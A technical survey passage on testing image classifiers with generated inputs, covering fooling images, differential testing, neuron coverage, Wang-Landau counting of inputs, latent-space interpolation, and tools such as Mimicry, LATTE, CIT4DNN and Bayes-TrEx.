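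Nguyen and colleagues tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. This defence failed on digits. They repeated the cycle of search and retraining 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the next search still reached 99.99% confidence. On photographs, a single round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the fooling class. It had largely learned to recognise the drawing method, which distinguishes those images from photographs but does not distinguish nonsense from recognisable objects.

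These networks are now old, and vision models have since become much better with at least some unfamiliar images. *LAION-C*, a benchmark from 2025, contains images with six types of distortion that its designers intended to be out-of-distribution even for models trained on web-scale collections. The images were difficult for Gemini and GPT-4o, which were current at the time. Yet the best models in *LAION-C* matched or outperformed the best human observers, whereas people had done better than models on earlier tests of this kind. The benchmark gives every model the same distorted pictures, which still show an object, so we can't infer from this result how those models would respond to images that a search had tuned against them.

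### Disagreement and neuron coverage

A fooling image plainly reveals an error because the network should not be confident about noise. For less extreme inputs, the tester needs to know the correct answer, and labelling thousands of generated images is expensive. Instead of labels, DeepXplore (Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana, 2017) uses disagreement between several networks trained for the same task. If two networks label a valid image differently, at least one is wrong.

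The search starts from a seed that all the networks assign to the same class c. It picks one network, j, to push away from the others, and maximises

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x) − λ₁F_j(x) + λ₂f_n(x),

where F_k(x) is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first two terms reward an image that the other networks still assign to c while network j does not. With three networks and λ₁ = 1, they add up to 0.9 when every network gives c a probability of 0.9, and to 1.5 when the probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The last term, f_n(x), is the activation of a neuron that no test so far has switched on. The search follows the gradient of the whole sum but allows only certain changes to the image, such as making it lighter or darker or covering part of it with a black rectangle. These restrictions do the work of a prior, though they don't guarantee that a person could still label the result.

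Disagreement between networks can't reveal errors that all of them share. This limit also applies to committees of molecular potentials. The images that fooled three network designs at once show that such errors exist.

Neuron coverage is adapted from software testing, where engineers measure how many lines or branches of a program their tests have run. It is the share of a network's neurons whose activation has exceeded a threshold on at least one test input. The analogy is weak because neurons act in combination. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns of on and off, but a single input that switches on all ten gives full coverage. A neuron that stays off is also less clearly linked to an error than a line of code that no test has run, which may contain a fault the tests could not have found.

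Other researchers have proposed finer measures of coverage. One divides each neuron's range of activations during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts activations outside that range. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 studies of such methods in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. These methods rely on the assumption that inputs that raise coverage are more likely to reveal errors. Guo and colleagues list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

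Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, give a further reason for doubt. They start from correctly classified images, apply changes such as fog, blur or altered brightness, and use one of seven coverage measures to guide further changes. They tested this on four standard image collections, including MNIST, with three ways of selecting seeds. The seven measures led to broadly similar coverage and similar gains from retraining, but their running times differed greatly. The fastest, which is based on how an image's internal representation relates to the centres of the classes, took about two hours on average. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and the version that divides each neuron's range into sections took more than two days.

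Retraining on the misclassified images raised accuracy on unseen images of the same kind by an average of 77.5 percentage points and lowered it on the original test images by only 0.37 points. If measures with such different definitions perform about equally well, the fog and blur themselves may cause most of the misclassifications, though only a comparison with unguided changes could show this. The method of choosing seeds made a larger difference. The share of seeds that led to at least one misclassification ranged from 7% to 78%, so some searches found all their failures near a few images.

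### From finding inputs to counting them

A search can find an input that produces a certain output, but it doesn't show whether such inputs are rare exceptions or make up nearly everything the network assigns to a class. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, set out to count them.

They consider classifiers with two classes and a single output, the logit z. The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^−z), so when z is strongly negative, the classifier is nearly certain of the other class. They want to estimate ρ(z), the number of possible images that give output z. Drawing images at random would work in principle, but there are about 10^1888 possible images, so even a billion draws would show only the most common outputs.

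Physicists have a similar problem when they estimate the density of states of a physical system, which is the number of arrangements that have a given energy. The logarithm of this number is the entropy S. Wang and Landau's 2001 algorithm estimates S for every energy, including those that random arrangements almost never have. Liu and colleagues treat an image as the arrangement and the network's output as its energy.

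The algorithm divides the range of outputs into bins, here one unit wide, and keeps two numbers for each: a running estimate of S and a count of visits. Both start at zero. At every step it proposes a change to the current image x, giving x′, and accepts the change with probability

min(1, e^(S(x) − S(x′)) × q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)).

S(x) is the current estimate for the bin that contains the output for x, and q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The rule favours moves into bins with low estimates. After each step, whether or not the image has changed, the algorithm adds a fixed amount to the estimate for the current image's bin, so the longer it stays among common outputs, the less likely it is to accept more of them. Once the visits are roughly even across the bins, it resets the visit counts, halves the amount it adds at each step and starts another round. Liu and colleagues treat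 the counts as even when the largest exceeds the smallest by less than the average. For example, if the average is 100 visits, counts ranging from 60 to 140 are even enough.

To see why even visits mean correct estimates, suppose that a million inputs give output A, only one gives output B, and each proposal picks an input at random. The true difference in S is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. From B, almost every proposal leads to A, but the rule accepts only one in a million of them. From A, only one proposal in a million leads to B, and the rule always accepts it. The sampler therefore spends equal time on both outputs. It takes about a million steps to switch from one to the other, and if A had 10^800 times as many inputs as B, it would in practice never switch.

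Liu and colleagues solve this by replacing the random proposals with ones guided by a gradient. They interpolate S between neighbouring bins so that it has a slope, then combine this slope with the network's gradient to find how each pixel affects S. The sampler favours pixel changes that lead towards rarer outputs, and the ratio of the two q terms in the acceptance rule corrects for this preference. The gradient guides changes to the pixels as it does in the search for a class score, except that the target moves to whichever outputs the sampler has visited least.

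### What the sampler found on digits

Liu and colleagues first tested the sampler on a small network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, each black or white. The network got 99.7% of its test images right. There are only 2^25 possible images of this size, about 34 million, so they could run the network on all of them. The sampler's histogram of outputs matched the full count almost exactly. The most common output was about −5, which means the network labels most random patterns as zeros.

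The second network classified zeros and ones at the normal size of 28 by 28 pixels, with a test accuracy of 97.8%. The new sampler covered outputs from −55 to 18 within two rounds. The older sampler, which used random proposals, stayed between −55 and −53 for 60 million steps, which took about ten days. Real test digits gave outputs between −20 and 12, but nearly every possible image gives an output near −55. The probability of a one is about 10^−24 there, so the network labels these images as zeros with extreme confidence.

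The researchers then collected 200 images for each interval of outputs, taking one after every 50,000 pixel changes to avoid near-copies. They inspected hundreds of these images and found no recognisable digit, even where the output was strongly positive. As the output rose, more of the images had a black background. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network relies on the background more than on the shape of the digit. Finding no digit among 200 independent samples is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.5%, so the inspection shows only that recognisable images are a small minority.

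Liu and colleagues report that images with an output of 18 are rarer than those near −55 by a factor of e^5500. This can't be correct, because there are only about e^4347 images of this size. At least the far end of the histogram, which they took from the fifth round, must have been badly wrong. Their check on small images could hardly have revealed such an error, since log counts there span at most about 17 units (the logarithm of 2^25), while the larger histogram spans thousands. It seems reasonable to trust the trend that more confident "ones" are rarer, but to ignore the exact factors.

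Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has proved that their combination of the older algorithm and gradient proposals converges, although each has a convergence guarantee on its own. They tried a ResNet-18 too, a deeper network that got every test digit right. Its outputs ranged down to about −220, with an abrupt drop in the histogram near −33, and the run had not converged when they reported it. They therefore draw no conclusions about how its counts compare with those of the simpler network.

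### Precision and recall over all images

A histogram of outputs doesn't say how many of the images deserve their label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, add human judgement. People look at a sample of images from each bin and score each one from 0 (not a one at all) to 1 (clearly a one). The average score in a bin is r(z). If the classifier accepts every image with an output of at least λ, then

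precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), with both sums over z ≥ λ.

Precision is the share of images the classifier accepts as a 1 that people also call a 1. Recall has the same numerator, but its denominator is the total number of images that people would call a 1. Nobody knows that total, but it is the same for every network, so we can compare networks' recall using the numerators alone.

For example, suppose a million images have an output near 10, with an average score of 0.9, and a billion have an output near 5, with an average score of 0.1. With the threshold at 10, precision is 0.9 and the numerator is 900,000. With the threshold at 5, the numerator rises to about 101 million, but precision falls to about 0.1 because it depends almost completely on the larger bin. In real histograms, neighbouring bins differ in size by far larger factors, so the precision at any threshold nearly equals the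 average score of the most crowded bin above it.

The method therefore needs few labels. For one network, Liu and colleagues found that the precision-recall curve settled with 40 to 50 labelled images per bin. The simple convolutional network had a precision of almost zero at every threshold. A ResNet trained on images with added noise did best. People gave its images an average score of 0.83 at an output of 40 and 0.90 at 43, and most looked like a one behind static. A multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutions, came second, although many of its "ones" were zeros with background and foreground swapped.

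Conventional tests had not clearly separated these networks. On ordinary test digits, four of them scored between 99.81 and 100 out of 100 on a summary of precision and recall. When the researchers replaced the zeros with images from other datasets, the networks' ranking depended on the dataset.

An automatic score did not reliably replace the human judges. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features that a separate network computes for generated images with those it computes for real ones, and a lower value is better. The convolutional network's images scored 346 to 365, slightly better than the noise-trained ResNet's 360 to 376, although people gave the convolutional network's images 0 and the ResNet's at least 0.83. Such images are far outside the training distribution of the network that computes the features.

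Liu and colleagues found similar failures on other tasks. A classifier of aeroplanes and cars had 93% test accuracy but a precision of almost zero. DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, had 91% test accuracy and similarly low precision. The inputs it scored as most positive were word sequences that contained a few favourable terms but made no sense as sentences.

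### A count of noise, and a smaller space

Almost all the images in a uniform count over pixel values are static. If a digit has 500 background pixels, only about one random image in 10^500 has all of them in the darkest tenth of the brightness range, and even that image need not contain a digit. Static will therefore fill every bin unless the network is extraordinarily reliable at keeping it out. Near-zero precision then shows that the network does not reject noise, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had already shown by simpler means. It is little evidence of how the network handles images that a postcode reader might receive.

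Liu and colleagues defend the uniform count by arguing that, without prior knowledge of the inputs, every image should count equally. This removes the tester's choice of test set, and the noise-trained ResNet shows that a network can do well on it. They also point out that an attacker might use patterns that look like noise. But the uniform count is also a choice because, like density, it depends on the scale used for brightness. It also requires more than classification, since a network has to learn something about p(x) to tell digits from everything else. Liu and colleagues speculate that a perfect classifier over all images would also be a perfect generator.

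Physicists multiply the density of states by the Boltzmann weight, which makes the countless high-energy arrangements irrelevant. The sampler uses the network's output in place of energy, but the output provides no such weight, because a high or low output doesn't make an image more likely to occur. The count therefore leaves out p(x), just as gradient ascent on a class score does.

In *OmniInput*, the journal version of the framework, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) address this by counting inputs from internet-scale data instead of all pixel patterns. They again estimate a distribution of outputs and calculate precision and recall from it with a modest amount of human labelling. They checked the method in a space small enough to enumerate, then applied it to vision models and several language models, including versions of GPT-2 and OLMo.

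In such a space, static no longer outnumbers everything else, and low precision would mean that a model fails on material people actually produce. The drawback is that the inputs are less novel. Text already online may well resemble what a web-trained language model saw in training, and a count of existing data leaves out inputs that nobody has written yet. The uniform count had the opposite problem, since it included every strange input but gave almost no weight to the believable ones.

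*Model-diff* (2024) applies this kind of counting to the disagreement between two language models. It samples inputs to which model A assigns high probability and counts them by how much model B disagrees. People then score samples of these inputs as good or bad. If precision and recall are both low, model A assigns high probability to many bad inputs, and model B's disagreement is reasonable. The human scores therefore indicate which model is wrong, whereas DeepXplore could establish only that at least one network was.

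## Interpolation in a latent space

A search over raw pixels is unconstrained, but a generator can constrain it, because it turns nearly every code drawn from its latent distribution into something like its training data. A simple test is to pick two codes and look at the images generated from codes between them.

Interpolation between codes z₀ and z₁ means choosing a path z(t) that starts at z₀ when t = 0 and ends at z₁ when t = 1, then using the generator G to decode points along it into images G(z(t)). The straight path is z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁. Blending the two decoded images applies the same formula to their pixels, giving (1 − t)G(z₀) + tG(z₁), which would match the interpolated images if G were linear. Halfway between a face looking left and a face looking right, the blend shows two faint faces, whereas a good generator may produce one face looking at the camera.

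### Why a straight line leaves the shell

A straight line between two points on the thin shell of Gaussian codes passes inside the shell. Each coordinate of the midpoint is the average of two independent standard normal numbers, so its variance is 1/2. In 512 dimensions, the midpoint's squared length is therefore about 256 and its length about 16.0. The codes' lengths average about 22.6 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the midpoint is about nine standard deviations inside the shell.

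In d dimensions, the gap is about 0.41√d standard deviations. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives an example in 100 dimensions, where the length falls from 10 to 7, a little over four standard deviations. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses codes with 36,864 dimensions, so its gap is about 80 standard deviations.

In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) formed 1,250 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair from one class, and ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 backwards to find a latent code for each photograph. A separate classifier should recognise the shared class in every image generated along the path between the two codes. On straight paths, it did so for only 3.92% of the images.

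### Keeping to the generator's distribution

White's remedy is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ] z₀ + [sin(tθ)/sin θ] z₁,

where θ is the angle between the codes. Independent codes in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so at the midpoint each weight is about sin 45°/sin 90°, or 0.707, where the straight line has 0.5. The squared length is then 0.5 × 512 + 0.5 × 512 = 512, which restores the length of 22.6. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023), this preserves the distribution of codes only in the limit of many dimensions.

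Bodin and colleagues instead correct the distribution directly, as *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) had also done for interpolation. They start from any weighted sum y = Σ w_k z_k of independent codes with mean μ and covariance Σ. The sum has mean αμ and covariance βΣ, where α is the sum of the weights and β the sum of their squares. The corrected code

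z = (1 − α/√β)μ + y/√β

has the same distribution as the codes that went into it. When μ is zero, the correction simply divides by √β. For a midpoint, β is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the result matches spherical interpolation between perpendicular codes. The formula also works for more than two codes. The average of 25 codes in 512 dimensions has a length of only about 4.5, and the correction multiplies it by 5.

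On the ImageNet pairs, the classifier recognised the class in 64.6% of images with spherical interpolation and 67.4% with the corrected sums. Most of the improvement over straight lines therefore comes from restoring the length. Since each pair shared a class, the experiment provides little evidence about paths between classes, which interest testers more.

A code can have the right length and still look unlike any random draw, as does a code of length 22.6 whose 512 coordinates all equal 1. When Bodin and colleagues gave two image generators codes of the most likely length whose coordinates were all equal, neither produced a realistic picture. Some codes recovered from real photographs reproduce the photograph well, but their values are not distributed like a Gaussian sample, and paths between them often contain poor images. A standard normality test can flag such codes in advance. White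 also warns of "dead zones", regions that the Gaussian covers but the training data never filled.

### Shortest paths under the decoder's geometry

Equal steps in a latent space need not change the image by equal amounts. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, therefore measure a path by how much the decoded image changes along it. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the code, a small step dz changes the image by J dz, whose squared length is dzᵀJᵀJ dz. With M = JᵀJ, the length of the path is

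∫ √(z′(t)ᵀ M z′(t)) dt,

and the shortest path, or geodesic, minimises this integral.

The decoder of a VAE can output a standard deviation σ for each pixel as well as a mean image μ. The expected M is then J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ. The second term lengthens paths through regions where the decoder is uncertain, so the shortest path tends to go around them. This works only if σ is large away from the training data, but an ordinary decoder's σ is arbitrary there. Arvanitidis and colleagues replaced the part of the network that outputs σ with one whose σ grows with distance from the training codes.

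In a VAE trained on handwritten zeros and ones, the image changed abruptly from one digit to the other along the straight path, and more smoothly along the geodesic. In testing, an abrupt change in the image will usually cause a jump in the tested model's output that is not a fault in the model. But geodesics require solving differential equations for each pair of codes, and they may not improve much on straight lines. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on faces and house numbers, so straight lines were close to the shortest paths.

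### Turning a path into a test

Suppose a path runs from a generated 4 to a generated 9, and the model under test labels both ends correctly. The tester decodes perhaps 50 evenly spaced points and records the model's probability for each class. Where neighbouring points get different labels, the tester locates the change more precisely by bisection, decoding the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating. Ten repetitions narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024. The initial scan is necessary because bisection finds only one change, and the label may switch to 9 and back to 4 before its final switch.

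The tester ends up with two almost identical images that the model labels differently. Any classifier that labels one end of the interpolation 4 and the other end 9 must switch somewhere, so the different labels don't show a fault on their own. People have to look at the images to judge whether the model switched in the right place. If both are plainly 4s, the model has switched too early and misclassified one of them.

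### Halfway between a 4 and a 9

Many people write a 4 with an open top, and closing the gap turns it into a 9. Halfway along the path from the 4 to the 9, the gap is nearly closed. The correct label for a real digit is the one its writer intended, but nobody wrote this digit, so its label can only be judged by how people read it.

If half of the readers see a 4 and half see a 9, either label is defensible and the best probabilities are about 0.5 each. A model that gives the 4 a probability of 0.99 is overconfident, even though its label is defensible. A common penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the label a reader chose. Averaged over the readers, the penalty is 2.3 for the overconfident model and 0.69 for a model that gives each label 0.5.

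The same comparison helps decide whether an abrupt flip or a gradual loss of confidence is a fault. Suppose the share of readers who see a 4 falls from 95% to 5% between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6. A model whose probability drops from 0.95 to 0.05 within a thousandth of the path is overconfident through most of that stretch. A model whose probability declines slowly from t = 0.1 to t = 0.9 is underconfident about clear 4s and clear 9s. Both models can switch labels at t = 0.5, so bisection alone would not distinguish them. Either pattern seems to be a fault only where it departs from what readers see, and finding those departures requires readers' judgements along the whole path.

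This pair of digits also suits the method unusually well. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes AmbiGuess, a tool for making images that lie between two classes. One of its images adds the top stroke of a 7 to a 0, and both digits are clearly visible. Another is meant to lie between a 1 and a 4, but a viewer can identify the digits only when told what to look for. For most pairs of clothing types, realistic ambiguity is impossible, and the tool produces two garments laid over each other. There is no good answer to whether a model should call such an image a boot or a shirt.

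### Mixing the style codes of two classes

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that automates the search for midpoints. Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a GAN in which a small network first converts the Gaussian code into a style code w, with a separate part for each layer of the image generator. In one version, the first three layers mostly control shape and viewpoint, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. Style codes do not follow a Gaussian, so the correction for length does not apply, and Mimicry mixes them linearly.

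Mimicry generates an image of the starting class and checks that the model labels it correctly. It then generates an example of the class that the model considers second most likely, and mixes the two style codes:

w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g.

Here κ contains a separate weight for each layer, so the mixture might take its shape from a car and its colours from a truck. An evolutionary search adjusts κ to minimise |p₁ − p₂|/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two classes. This ratio is about 0.89 for probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, and about 0.01 for 0.48 and 0.47. Another objective rewards values of κ that differ from those already tried.

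Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad, an older tool that adds noise to the codes of a VAE. On ten ImageNet classes, the starting class dropped out of the model's top two in 59% of Sinvad's results but only 7% of Mimicry's. Sinvad's images were also blurrier on more complex data. On every data set, people recognised the starting class in fewer than half of Mimicry's images, as expected for images designed to lie between classes.

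### Truncation

StyleGAN users often make images more typical by truncation, which moves a style code towards the average style code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Truncation leaves the code unchanged at ψ = 1 and moves it halfway to the average at ψ = 0.5. Lower values of ψ usually give more realistic but less varied images. Truncation is therefore also a kind of interpolation, between each code and the average code.

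*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compares two ways of using truncation. The first, code mixing, truncates a starting code, mixes in a rival class, and uses bisection to find the smallest share of the rival that changes the label, within limits on how much the image may change. An adaptive version lowers the truncation parameter ψ for each code separately until the image passes automatic checks. The second method, which the abstract calls random truncation, uses no rival class and lowers ψ step by step until the label changes.

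The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). For each setting, two assessors judged whether each of 25 images was a valid example of its original class. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between accepted images.

| Data set | Method | Accepted | Diversity | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | mixing, no truncation | 44% | 0.194 | 2.2% |
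| MNIST | mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 4.4% |
| MNIST | mixing, adaptive | 60% | 0.252 | 9.3% |
| MNIST | truncation alone | 76% | 0.156 | 3.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | mixing, no truncation | 92% | 0.240 | 5.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 96% | 0.166 | 6.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | mixing, adaptive | 88% | 0.214 | 13.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | truncation alone | 100% | 0.227 | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | mixing, no truncation | 52% | 0.424 | 4.7% |
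| CIFAR-10 | mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 68% | 0.383 | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | mixing, adaptive | 52% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | truncation alone | 64% | 0.386 | 6.0% |

Merabishvili and colleagues define the fault rate as the share of accepted images that the model misclassifies, but their published figures equal accepted images divided by starting codes tried. On MNIST without truncation, for example, 11 accepted images from 504 codes give 2.2%. The published rate is therefore closer to the search's yield, and a low value may only mean that label changes were hard to find.

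On Fashion-MNIST, truncation alone had twice the fault rate of the best mixing setting, and the assessors accepted every image. The abstract's claim that code mixing had the higher fault rate and also improved diversity and validity therefore does not hold on that dataset. Among the mixing settings, the adaptive version had the highest fault rate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a fixed ψ of 0.5 had the highest on CIFAR-10, at 13.5%. Each setting's acceptance rate is based on 25 images, so the difference between 64% and 68% is one image.

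One digit shows how truncation can help. At ψ = 1 the assessors rejected the image, although the model gave it the intended label. At ψ = 0.55 they accepted it, but the model's label changed. This looks like a real error on a fairly typical image. However, the assessors' question was lenient, and someone shown the image halfway between a 4 and a 9 might accept it as either digit.

### Moving each seed towards many anchors

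Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, start from real images and never try to reach the midpoint. Their tool, LATTE, uses a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that replaces each piece of a code with the nearest entry in a learned list before decoding it. LATTE encodes a seed along with many images from other classes, called anchors. It divides the line from the seed to each anchor into ten steps and, by default, takes the third:

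z = z_seed + 0.3(z_anchor − z_seed).

LATTE then decodes the result and checks whether the model's prediction has changed. It is fast because each anchor gives one test without any search. For the image classifier ResNet-50, it generated and ran 10,000 tests in 51 seconds, compared with 198 seconds for Mimicry. With the same budget, it reported 6,284 failures, against 5,429 for Mimicry and 815 for Sinvad. Its images also stayed closer to their seeds, as measured by the features of a separate vision network. Larger steps moved the images steadily further from the seeds, while the number of failures levelled off after the third or fourth step. Beyond the fifth step, the images increasingly resembled the anchor.

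The failure counts should be read with caution. For the digit classifier LeNet-5, Duan and colleagues report 2,875 failures in the main comparison but over 4,300 in a later experiment with the same step size. They also count every changed prediction as a failure, though they acknowledge that such a change is not definitive evidence of a semantic error. Moving an image 30% of the way towards another class may change its correct label. Encoding and decoding can also alter an image, and the experiment on step size starts at a step size of one, so it does not show how many predictions would change with no step.

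### Paths that never leave familiar territory

If z₀ and z₁ are drawn independently from the generator's Gaussian, the corrected midpoint of Bodin and colleagues has exactly the same distribution as a new draw, so images from such midpoints are on average no more unusual than images from random codes. Corrected interpolation therefore puts fairly ordinary images in a useful order, which helps locate a decision boundary but produces few novel images. Points on an uncorrected straight line don't follow the generator's Gaussian, but the added strangeness in their images comes largely from generator errors.

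This argument does not strictly apply to Mimicry and LATTE, because their codes do not follow a Gaussian and both methods are designed to target the region between classes. Mixing layers can also combine one object's shape with another's colours in a way that no training image does. It is still unclear how far such images lie outside the training distribution. Weißl and colleagues describe tests of this kind as deviating from the training distribution in one place and as in-distribution in another.

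An interpolation path contains only inputs that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on digits, a path between two of its latent codes is unlikely to pass through a legible letter. If the generator and the model under test were both trained only on daytime street images, the model can pass every test along every path and still fail after dark.

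## Sampling and searching with a generative model

A path between two random codes crosses mostly ordinary images. A tester can also pick codes that the generator's Gaussian would rarely produce, search for codes whose images the model under test gets wrong, or use a generator that accepts a written description. Testers have found failures with all three approaches, which depend on what the generator learned from its own training data.

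### Codes the generator would rarely draw

*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents CIT4DNN, a tool that selects codes by how unusual their length is. For handwritten digits, it uses a VAE whose codes have nine coordinates. Their average length is about 2.9, and 99% of random codes are between 1.3 and 4.9 long. The rarest band that Dola and colleagues tested lies outside the central 99.99% of lengths but inside the central 99.9999%. About one random code in 10,000 falls in this band, which includes both codes very near the origin (0.44 to 0.75 long) and very long ones (5.95 to 6.8).

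A rule about a code's length does not control its direction, so CIT4DNN borrows a technique from software testing. It divides each coordinate's range into 20 equally probable intervals and requires that, for any three coordinates, every possible combination of their intervals occurs in at least one code. Nine coordinates give 84 sets of three with 8,000 combinations each, or up to 672,000 in all. Each code covers one combination from each set, so covering them all takes at least 8,000 codes. CIT4DNN used 14,658 for the band that holds 99% of codes. Covering every combination of all nine coordinates would take 512 billion. If a code's coordinates are in the right intervals but its length is wrong, a constraint solver finds a nearby code that satisfies both conditions.

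Random sampling covers the rare band more slowly and less completely than CIT4DNN. In an hour, it produced 1.5 billion codes for the digits, of which 158,000 fell in the band. Those covered 88% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,100 codes in 74 seconds.

As in DeepXplore, Dola and colleagues count a fault when two models trained for the same task disagree. For steering and aircraft taxiing, where the output is a number, the two outputs must have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range.

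| Data set | Faults, band with 99% of codes | Faults, rarest band |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving (Udacity) | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The rate rises on four of the five data sets and stays flat on the driving data. Dola and colleagues suggest that it stayed flat because the number of driving tests did not grow. That seems unlikely, since the number of house-number tests barely changed either and their faults rose by a third. The driving VAE was also the weakest of the five: only 27% of the real test images had a generated image close to them, compared with 57% or more for the other data sets. Its rare codes may therefore not correspond to rare scenes.

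It is harder to tell whether the extra faults are errors. The two digit models misclassify 0.95% and 1.47% of real test digits, so they can disagree on at most 2.4% of them. They disagreed on twice that share of generated digits even in the ordinary band, so those images were already harder, or less legible, than real ones. Dola and colleagues measured realism only for the ordinary band, and they expect images from far enough out to stop resembling the training data. A disagreement about an illegible image is not a mistake by either model, so the rise from 5% to 20% could come from brittle models, illegible digits or both.

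### Searching for codes that cause failures

CIT4DNN generates all its images before running the models under test. Sinvad, the VAE tool compared with Mimicry and LATTE, uses the tested model's response to guide each step of its search. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) describes two versions of this search.

The simpler method is hill climbing. It starts from a random code or the code of a test image and adds a random number from a standard Gaussian to one coordinate. It then decodes the result, runs the model on the image and computes a score. If the score improves, the search continues from the new code. Otherwise, it returns to the previous code and tries another change.

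The score can be a measure of surprise, based on how rare the model's activations are for an image. Sinvad uses the activations in the layer just before the output and estimates their rarity from the training images. Rarer activations mean more surprise, and the search aims for a chosen level of it. Kang and colleagues ran the same search on pixels and on codes. The pixel search reached the same score with static, or with a digit covered in static, while the code search produced images that looked like digits.

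This rule does not keep the code in the shell where the generator's training codes lie. The digit codes in this experiment have 400 coordinates, so a random one has a length of about 20. If the score does not depend on length, each accepted change adds 1 to the squared length on average. After 400 accepted changes, the code would have a length of about 28, which random draws almost never reach. A long search can therefore drift into the region where odd images come from decoder errors.

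The second version is a genetic search for images near a decision boundary. It keeps a population of altered copies of a seed's code. Copies that leave the model's label unchanged get an infinitely bad score, and the others score better the closer they are to the seed's code. Crossover, small mutations and selection then move the population towards the seed while keeping the label changed. On the resulting digit images, the model's top two probabilities differed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test digits.

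Kang and colleagues used this search to gauge mislabelling in a classifier's training data, which doesn't require judging any single image. They mixed up the labels of two digits, such as 6 and 7, in a chosen share of the training images, and trained a new classifier for each share. They then counted how often the search could turn a seed of one class into an image that the classifier assigned to the other. For shares up to 10%, this success rate tracked the amount of mislabelling more closely than the error rate on ordinary test images did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.53 respectively. On small photographs, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. With 20% or more of the labels mixed up, the two measures did about equally well.

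### Sampling images that get a chosen output

A search returns the best code it happens to reach, with no indication of how typical that code is among all those that would have served. Booth and colleagues (2021) take a different approach in *Bayes-TrEx*, which samples inputs for which the model gives a chosen output. Suppose the tester wants images to which the model gives a probability near v for some class. With f(G(z)) as the model's probability for the image decoded from code z, the sampler draws codes with a density proportional to

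p(z) × exp(−(f(G(z)) − v)²/(2σ²)).

The first factor is the generator's density, which favours ordinary codes. The second penalises outputs far from the target v, and σ sets how strictly. With v = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, a code whose image gets a probability of 0.55 keeps 61% of its weight, while one whose image gets 0.9 keeps about 10^−14. The sampler makes small changes to the code and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that makes the samples follow this density in the long run.

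The formula has the same structure as the objective for molecules, with the generator's density in place of the Boltzmann weight. Static dominated the uniform count over pixels, but this sample will mostly contain the kinds of images that the generator produces often and that the model gives the chosen output. To look for confident errors, a tester could use a generator that makes only 7s and sample images that the model calls a 1 with a probability of 0.99. The drawback is that p(z) steers the sampler away from the rare codes that CIT4DNN seeks out.

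### Better generators for richer images

The decoder limits how well a search over codes can work. Kang and colleagues measured how much a VAE degrades images before any search begins, using photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A ten-class classifier correctly labeled 67.4% of the original test images, 59.5% of those reconstructed by a very deep VAE, and 32.6% of those reconstructed by a simple VAE.

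In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models on five image classification tasks of increasing complexity, and collected 364 human evaluations of whether the images were valid and had kept their labels. VAEs were sufficient for simple data such as MNIST, so a tester with a simple task does not need a large generator. For ImageNet photographs, diffusion models produced more valid images that the classifier misclassified. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark's search, GIFTbench, which swaps parts of codes between members of a population and adds noise of varying strength.

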